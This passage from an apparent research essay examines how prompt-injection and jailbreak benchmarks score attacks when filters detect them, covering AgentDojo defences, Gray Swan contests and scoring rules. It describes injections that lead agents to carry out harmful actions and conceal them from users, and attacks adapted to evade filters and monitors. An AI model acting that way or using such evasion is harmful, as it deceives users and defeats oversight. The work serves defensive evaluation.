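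With the Sanitizer, the agent completed 69% of user tasks under attack on AgentDojo, compared with 21% for the detector that aborts. The Sanitizer's effect when there is no attack is less clear. Benign utility with the Sanitizer was 74%, which is lower than the 83% that Bhagwatkar and colleagues report for an undefended agent but higher than the 69% in the original AgentDojo paper. On τ-bench, which consists of long customer conversations, the Sanitizer did not measurably reduce benign utility, while an injection detector reduced it from 52% to 7%.

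Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the benchmarks are too easy and partly broken, not that a simple filter has solved prompt injection. In Agent Security Bench, an attack succeeds if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, but the benchmark adds those tools to the agent's selection. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the ASR fell from 73.6% to 9.3% with no defence. Some of the attacker's tools also do nothing harmful, which the researchers say explains the 16.3% ASR that remained with the Sanitizer.

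AgentDojo had different faults. One injection replaced the contents of a bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent couldn't complete the task even if it ignored the attacker. Another task counted as failed if the agent sent an extra message along with the correct one. Correcting such faults raised an undefended agent's utility under attack from 61% to 72%, so some of the failures attributed to the attack were caused by errors in the benchmark.

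The researchers then tried three attacks on AgentDojo's messaging tasks, in order of strength: the benchmark's standard attack, injections disguised as trustworthy information, and injections that a language model revised using feedback from the defence. The Sanitizer stopped every standard attack, but its cumulative ASR rose to 12.5% with the disguised injections and 30% with the revised ones. The cumulative ASR for PromptArmor, which finds and deletes injections, reached 75.5%.

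So even perfectly timed detection supports a lower score only if attackers can't easily adapt (premise 4). Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include adaptive attacks and report both kinds of utility next to the ASR. They would drop InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench and use a corrected version of AgentDojo. The standard tests may also no longer distinguish well between models, since OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated commonly used robustness evaluations.

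### Attacks that the user doesn't notice

When the user is the victim, the user may also be the last person who can detect the attack. At least one public contest has made detection by the user part of its definition of success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on this contest, which Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for 41 scenarios in which an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer.

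An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its final reply to the user concealed both the injection and the action. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the concealment. Seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. Dziemian and colleagues focus on the final reply because users tend to read it. Users can often open a log of the agent's actions too, but these logs are too long and complex for most people to check.

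In one scenario, a user asks which emails are urgent. Instructions hidden in a marketing email tell the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The attack counts as successful if the agent does this and then presents an ordinary-looking summary.

The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates aren't estimates of how often attacks succeed in real use, because participants could read the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause.

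The concealment condition had a large effect on the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the concealment condition in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met the condition in only 24% of the attempts where it carried out the harmful action, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of all attempts. Gemini's rate is therefore 17 times as high as Claude's with the condition and about eight times as high without it.

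Whether the condition is fair depends on the harm. In the email scenario, a user who learns what happened can open the message and meet the deadline, so an attack that the agent reveals does little damage. In another scenario, the injection succeeds only if a coding agent runs a destructive command and then describes it to the user as useful maintenance. If the agent runs the command but describes it neutrally, the attack counts as a failure, even though the files may be gone. For irreversible actions like this one, how often agents carry out the action is the better measure of harm.

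The condition also covers only what the user can see. Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any filters they normally run with their models, so an attack that counts as concealed might still have triggered a filter in a real product.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest that did not require concealment. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition on AgentDojo tasks in which an attack scored only if the agent also completed the user's own task. Such an attack is harder to notice, because a user whose task has failed may look for the reason. In their main results, however, they counted every attack that achieved the attacker's goal, to match their automated tests.

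Gray Swan has repeated the contest with the concealment rule several times since 2025. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its scenarios involve irreversible actions such as leaking private data, destroying data and making unintended payments. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that a larger contest with $300,000 in prizes began in October 2026. It targets the agent software that companies use in production, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that all models on the public platform have guardrails. Its results could therefore reflect deployed systems better than those of the earlier contest, which excluded the companies' filters.

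## Ways of putting detectability into the score, compared

The Gray Swan contests made concealment from the user part of the definition of success. A jailbreak benchmark could treat filters in a similar way, but there are several possible rules, and the choice between them can reverse a ranking. There are six main options:

- Ignore detection and count every success.
- Exclude an attack if the filter catches more than half of its successes, and count every success of the remaining attacks.
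- Discount each caught success by a fixed weight.
- Count only undetected successes.
- Count an undetected success only if the attacker reaches it within a fixed number of flagged queries.
- Report several numbers and no total.

### One set of results, four rankings

Suppose three attacks each try the same 100 goals. A filter checks the prompts and answers and logs what it would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. Each attack may send many queries per goal, so the log also shows how many flagged queries came before the first undetected success.

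| Per 100 goals | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Caught successes | 88 | 20 | 36 |
| Undetected successes | 2 | 30 | 44 |
| Undetected successes within five flagged queries | 0 | 30 | 6 |

Attack A might be a well-known role-play template that nearly every filter recognises. Attack B might be a careful rewording that works on half the goals and is rarely flagged. Attack C might send many drafts until one gets through.

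The first five rules turn these results into scores as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore detection | 90 | 50 | 80 | A, C, B |
| Exclude attacks caught more than half the time | out | 50 | 80 | C, B |
| Discount caught successes by half | 46 | 40 | 62 | C, A, B |
| Count only undetected successes | 2 | 30 | 44 | C, B, A |
| Allow five flagged queries | 0 | 30 | 6 | B, C, A |

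Every attack except C comes last under at least one rule, and C never ranks below second. Under the sixth rule, the benchmark would publish the first table and leave the ranking to readers.

All of these scores describe the attacks as they were when tested against the filter. If someone can adapt A to get 60 undetected successes, A leads again even when only undetected successes count. By adapting a random-search attack to their perplexity filter, Boreiko and colleagues showed that a jump of that size is realistic.

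### Ignoring detection, or excluding detectable attacks

Most researchers ignore detection. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, and found that 20 evaluated attacks by attack success rate (ASR) alone. Like most scoring formulas, the one Maple and colleagues use for the MLCommons benchmark has no separate term for detection.

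An attack can rank first under this rule with a template that any classifier would recognise, as A does. But the rule has the advantage that scores don't change whenever someone releases a new filter.

Excluding detectable attacks makes the result depend heavily on a cut-off. Suppose the filter caught 41 of C's 80 successes instead of 36. C would be excluded, although it would still have 39 undetected successes, nine more than B. C's designer could then get it back in by giving up on two of the goals where the filter catches it, since 39 caught successes out of 78 is exactly half. This would make the attack slightly weaker but raise its score from nothing to 78.

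The rule also makes models harder to compare. The tests by Wang and colleagues showed that a filter can catch most of an attack's prompts for one model and fewer than half for another. With a cut-off at half of all prompts, that attack would count only toward the second model's score, so the two models' averages would cover different attacks.

### Choosing a weight for caught successes

A discount avoids the cut-off. If U is the number of undetected successes, K the number of caught ones and w a weight between 0 and 1, the score is

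U + w × K.

With w at 0, this is the same as counting only undetected successes, and with w at 1 it is the same as ignoring detection. The three attacks score

- A: 2 + 88w
- B: 30 + 20w
- C: 44 + 36w.

A ties with B when 2 + 88w = 30 + 20w, which gives w = 28/68, or about 0.41. It ties with C when 2 + 88w = 44 + 36w, which gives w = 42/52, or about 0.81. So A ranks last if w is below 0.41, second if w is between 0.41 and 0.81, and first if w is above 0.81.

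Choosing w on principle requires defining what it means. If the score is supposed to reflect harm, w should be the share of its harm that an attack still does despite being detected. That share is zero if a filter blocks the prompt, and close to 1 if the service bans the attacker only after they have copied the answer. A ranks last when w is zero and first when w is close to 1, and a real service may have both kinds of detection.

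The weight w would also have to account for the unknown share of attackers who adapt, so it can't be determined from existing measurements. Someone who wanted A to win could argue for 0.85, someone who wanted C to win could argue for 0.75, and both would sound reasonable. The temptation to choose a weight that favors a preferred winner is greatest if the designers set it after seeing the results.

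Some conclusions don't depend on the weight. C beats B at every value of w because it has more undetected successes and more caught ones. "C leads unless w is above 0.81" is also a good result to publish, and I expect it to mislead fewer people than a single score calculated at w = 0.5.

Antivirus testers handle a similar problem by putting the middle cases in their own category. Under AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Methodology*, testers always choose "Allow" when a security product asks the user whether to let a program run. They count the malware as blocked if the product still protects the computer, and record the case as "user-dependent" if the malware compromises it. A jailbreak benchmark could likewise add a "delivered but flagged" category between "blocked" and "undetected", to separate answers that never reached the user from those that an operator noticed too late.

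### Counting only undetected successes

Xin and colleagues define success this way, and some researchers already call the resulting rate ASR. *SelfGrader*, a 2026 paper on a jailbreak detector, defines ASR as the share of attempts that get past both the model and the guardrail, and also reports the share that get past the guardrail alone. Attack A would have an ASR of 90% under the usual definition and 2% under this one. A separate name, such as "undetected success rate", would prevent that confusion.

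The score depends on the filter as much as on the attack. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks with and without several defences, and reported the percentage by which each defence reduced the ASR. The table shows the ASR that remained on Mistral-7B, calculated from those percentages. Hidden State Guard is a defence that examines the model's internal representation of the prompt. ActorBreaker is an attack that spreads a request over several turns of conversation.

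| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 91% | 0.5% | 0% |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 60% | 3% |
| ActorBreaker | 76% | 60% | 52% |
| CodeAttacker | 73% | 3% | 0% |

LAA falls from first place to last under Llama Guard, much as A does in the invented example. PAIR and ActorBreaker are level with each other under Llama Guard but far apart under Hidden State Guard, so someone who read only the Llama Guard column would conclude that they were equally hard to detect.

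A benchmark could make results comparable by naming one public reference filter. Attack designers would then test their drafts against it. Tuning an attack this way can work very well, as Xin and colleagues' test with TAP and OpenAI's filter showed. If the reference filter protects a real service, the tuned attack is a realistic adaptive attack and the benchmark should include it. If the filter only stands in for the many filters that companies use, the tuned attack may exploit a quirk that no other filter shares, and its high score will be weak evidence that it can evade those filters.

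Defenders can also tune their filters to improve the score. A company that has the benchmark's attack prompts can train its filter to recognise them, or lower the threshold until the filter flags everything and the undetected success rate is zero.

Benchmark organisers could limit the tuning by publishing one filter for development and keeping others hidden for the final score. A large gap between an attack's results on the public and hidden filters would suggest that its designer had fitted it to the public one. Outsiders can't reproduce a score from a hidden filter, though the organisers could release each filter when they replace it. They would still need to report a false-positive rate beside the score.

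### Allowing a fixed number of flagged queries

This rule suits services that ban users. Unlike the cost formula of Debenedetti and colleagues, it doesn't require an estimate of how much a flag harms the attacker. It counts only suspicious queries, whereas He and colleagues limit all calls to the target.

The limit of five flags is arbitrary, but it greatly affects C's score. C reaches 6 goals with that limit and 44 with no limit, while B reaches 30 in both cases, so C must overtake B at some limit in between. A curve of undetected successes against flagged queries would show where, and each operator could read off the result for its own rules.

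The benchmark's designers also have to specify whether attackers may practise on a private copy of a similar model. If so, C might test its drafts privately and send only the best, and its 6 could rise a lot.

The rule can also give too high a score to a service that is harsh on its ordinary users. Suppose a filter flags 6% of harmless prompts and its errors are independent. A customer who sends 100 harmless prompts then has a 56% chance of getting more than five flags. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance is about 0.05%. A company could therefore ban people at the sixth flag only with the second filter, even if the first gave it a better score.

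### Reporting several numbers and no total

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tests safeguards for AI systems that act in physical settings, is a good example of this approach. It reports how often a guardrail fails to intervene against an unsafe instruction and, separately, how often the hazard occurs. The second rate is usually lower because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that the guardrail missed. The benchmark also reports false positives and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

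#### The Security Cube

A long list of metrics doesn't necessarily include detection. Xu and colleagues propose a framework called the Security Cube because they think that ASR alone misses too much. It has seven metrics for attacks, three for defences and three for judges. (Their introduction counts four for judges, but they define three.)

| | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Attacks | Success rate; stability over repeated trials; success on models other than the one the attack was developed on; the ratio of that success to the original success; concentration of success on a few models; difference between the model's internal representations of successful and failed prompts; cost in tokens and time |
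| Defences | Reduction in ASR; effect on ordinary tasks; extra cost in tokens, time and memory |
| Judges | Difference from the ASR that human labels give; agreement between annotators; cost |

None of the 13 measures detectability. The nearest is the defence success rate, the proportion by which a defence reduces the ASR:

(ASR without the defence − ASR with it) ÷ ASR without the defence.

This supplied the percentages behind the Llama Guard column, so the Security Cube contains much of the information that a detection-aware ranking needs. But it treats the reduction as a property of the defence and doesn't distinguish a filter that flags an attack from training that makes the model refuse it. A proportion also leaves out the starting ASR, so a defence that cuts ASR from 90% to 45% gets the same 50% as one that cuts it from 10% to 5%.

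Xu and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary tasks with mathematics and logic problems, so it is a weak substitute for a false-positive rate. A filter could block every question about chemistry or medicine and still pass that test.

An attack's cost doesn't show how detectable it is either. Xu and colleagues suggest that two very cheap attacks, Flip and CodeAttacker, suit stealthy use, but in their own defence tests Llama Guard cut both attacks' successes by 93% to 96% on the two models they tried.

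#### A separate score for detectability

*DREAM* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step attacks on AI agents, reports detectability as a separate number and leaves it out of its overall defence score. This number, "Attack Observability", is 100 minus the average stealth score of an attack's successful steps, so a high value should mean that those steps were easy to notice. Elsewhere, *DREAM* describes the same metric as the agent's ability to recognise a threat and cite a safety rule. The two can differ, since an agent may follow an instruction without suspicion while an outside monitor flags it at once.

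The observability score also adds little to the ranking, since the twelve models come in almost the same order by observability as by overall defence score. The way the score is averaged may explain this. If an attack with no successful steps counts as having zero stealth, a model that blocks more attacks automatically gets a higher observability score, whether or not the remaining attacks are easy to detect. A benchmark can avoid this by running an actual detector and calculating its detection rate only on successful attacks.

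#### What happened in tests of security products

Testers of security software have for years published results without a total score. MITRE Engenuity tests companies' products by imitating the methods of known hacking groups, and promises "no scores, rankings, or ratings" on its *ATT&CK Evaluations* page. Its *Terms of Use* forbid anyone from claiming to have "won".

Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* warns customers about vendors who pick a favourable figure and advertise it as a perfect score. The same could easily happen with jailbreaks, since a company whose filter flags every prompt could truthfully advertise that it detects 100% of attacks.

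According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, many practitioners struggle to interpret MITRE's evaluation results, because MITRE publishes a lot of data and doesn't judge which outcomes are better.

The extra numbers can still tell readers a lot that detection rates alone would not. In one round, MITRE added harmless activity to the tests and counted false alarms. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*) that some vendors had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

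AV-Comparatives gives each product a simple grade, called an award, and lowers it if the product raises too many false alarms. To count these, it checks whether the product wrongly blocks any of around a thousand popular web domains and about a hundred ordinary applications. In AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven of 20 products received the top award. A single grade suits people who want to choose a product quickly, but how far to lower it is a judgement about what users will tolerate, much like the weight in the discount rule.

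### Which rule suits which use

Researchers who rank attacks to find weak spots in a model's training should ignore detection. A red team preparing to test a particular service should instead rank its methods by how often they succeed without that service's filters detecting them. Excluding detectable attacks helps neither group, because someone might be able to adapt those attacks to evade detection.

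The right score for ranking models depends on whether the filters come with the model. A developer who plans to download a model and build filters around it should look at the bare-model ASR. A company buying access to a hosted service should look at undetected successes with the service's own safeguards on, and also at the flagged-query curve if the provider suspends accounts. A discount is a poor basis for either choice, because the right weight varies among hosted services and is 1 for a model that runs without monitoring.

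Counting only undetected successes is the natural way to score defences, provided that all the filters run at the same false-positive rate. Scoring a defence that relies on bans also requires the flagged-query limit, since the defence may have no effect on the first few queries.

None of the rules estimates how dangerous an attack is in use. The undetected success rate comes closest, but only if the benchmark also measures it after adaptation. For A, the rate would be 2% before adaptation and 60% after, and the true rate would depend on how many attackers can make or copy the adapted version. Publishing both figures is more honest than averaging them. Counts of flagged queries help later in the estimate, when working out how many attempts and accounts an attacker would use up.

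### What a report should state

Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers reporting an ASR define success and say whether the percentage counts goals or individual responses. Researchers should also record every limit on responses and searches, the stopping rules, the calls to helper models and the attacker's access to the target. They should check the judge against independent labels and, where possible, use a different model for it than the one that guides the attack.

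Two of their experiments support this advice. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When they limited each attack to five candidate answers per goal, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, 100 times each, without any jailbreak, and their strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. They therefore recommend testing the unaltered requests with the same number of tries as the attack, and plotting success against the number of tries.

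Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single combined indicator can hide what each factor contributes, and prefer separate measures. Filters and detection aren't among their items, so a report that takes defences into account has to add some:

- The filter and its version, including whether it checks prompts, answers or both. If the system has several filters, they should run together.
- The threshold, and whether it is the default or the researchers' own choice.
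- The false-positive rate at that threshold, with a description of the harmless inputs. On one set of harmless prompts, *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service, whereas Prompt Guard flagged every harmless prompt in Xin and colleagues' set-up.
- The attacker's knowledge of the filter, including any access to a private copy, and whether anyone adapted the attack to it.
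- The attempt limit and the way of counting. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success over all attempts from the share of goals on which any attempt succeeds. An attack that succeeds once in ten tries on every goal scores 10% by the first measure and 100% by the second.
- Results with and without the filter, goal by goal.

Variants of an attack count as attempts too. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran PAIR on Mistral-7B with three instruction templates. The best template succeeded on 69% of goals, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. An attacker who can switch templates has more chances to find a version that the filter misses, so the report should state how many variants the researchers tried.

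For attack C, a complete entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry for attack C |
|---|---|
| Filter | Invented filter, version 2.1, on prompts and answers |
| Threshold | 0.6 (default) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% on 10,000 prompts from ordinary users |
| Attacker's knowledge | Sees which queries the filter flags; no private copy; attack not adapted |
| Attempt limit | 50 queries per goal; one success is enough |
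| Successes without the filter | 80 of 100 goals |
| Undetected successes with the filter | 44 of 100 goals, 6 of them within five flagged queries |

If the researchers also publish the log for each goal, readers can calculate the score under another rule, with their own weight or flag limit.
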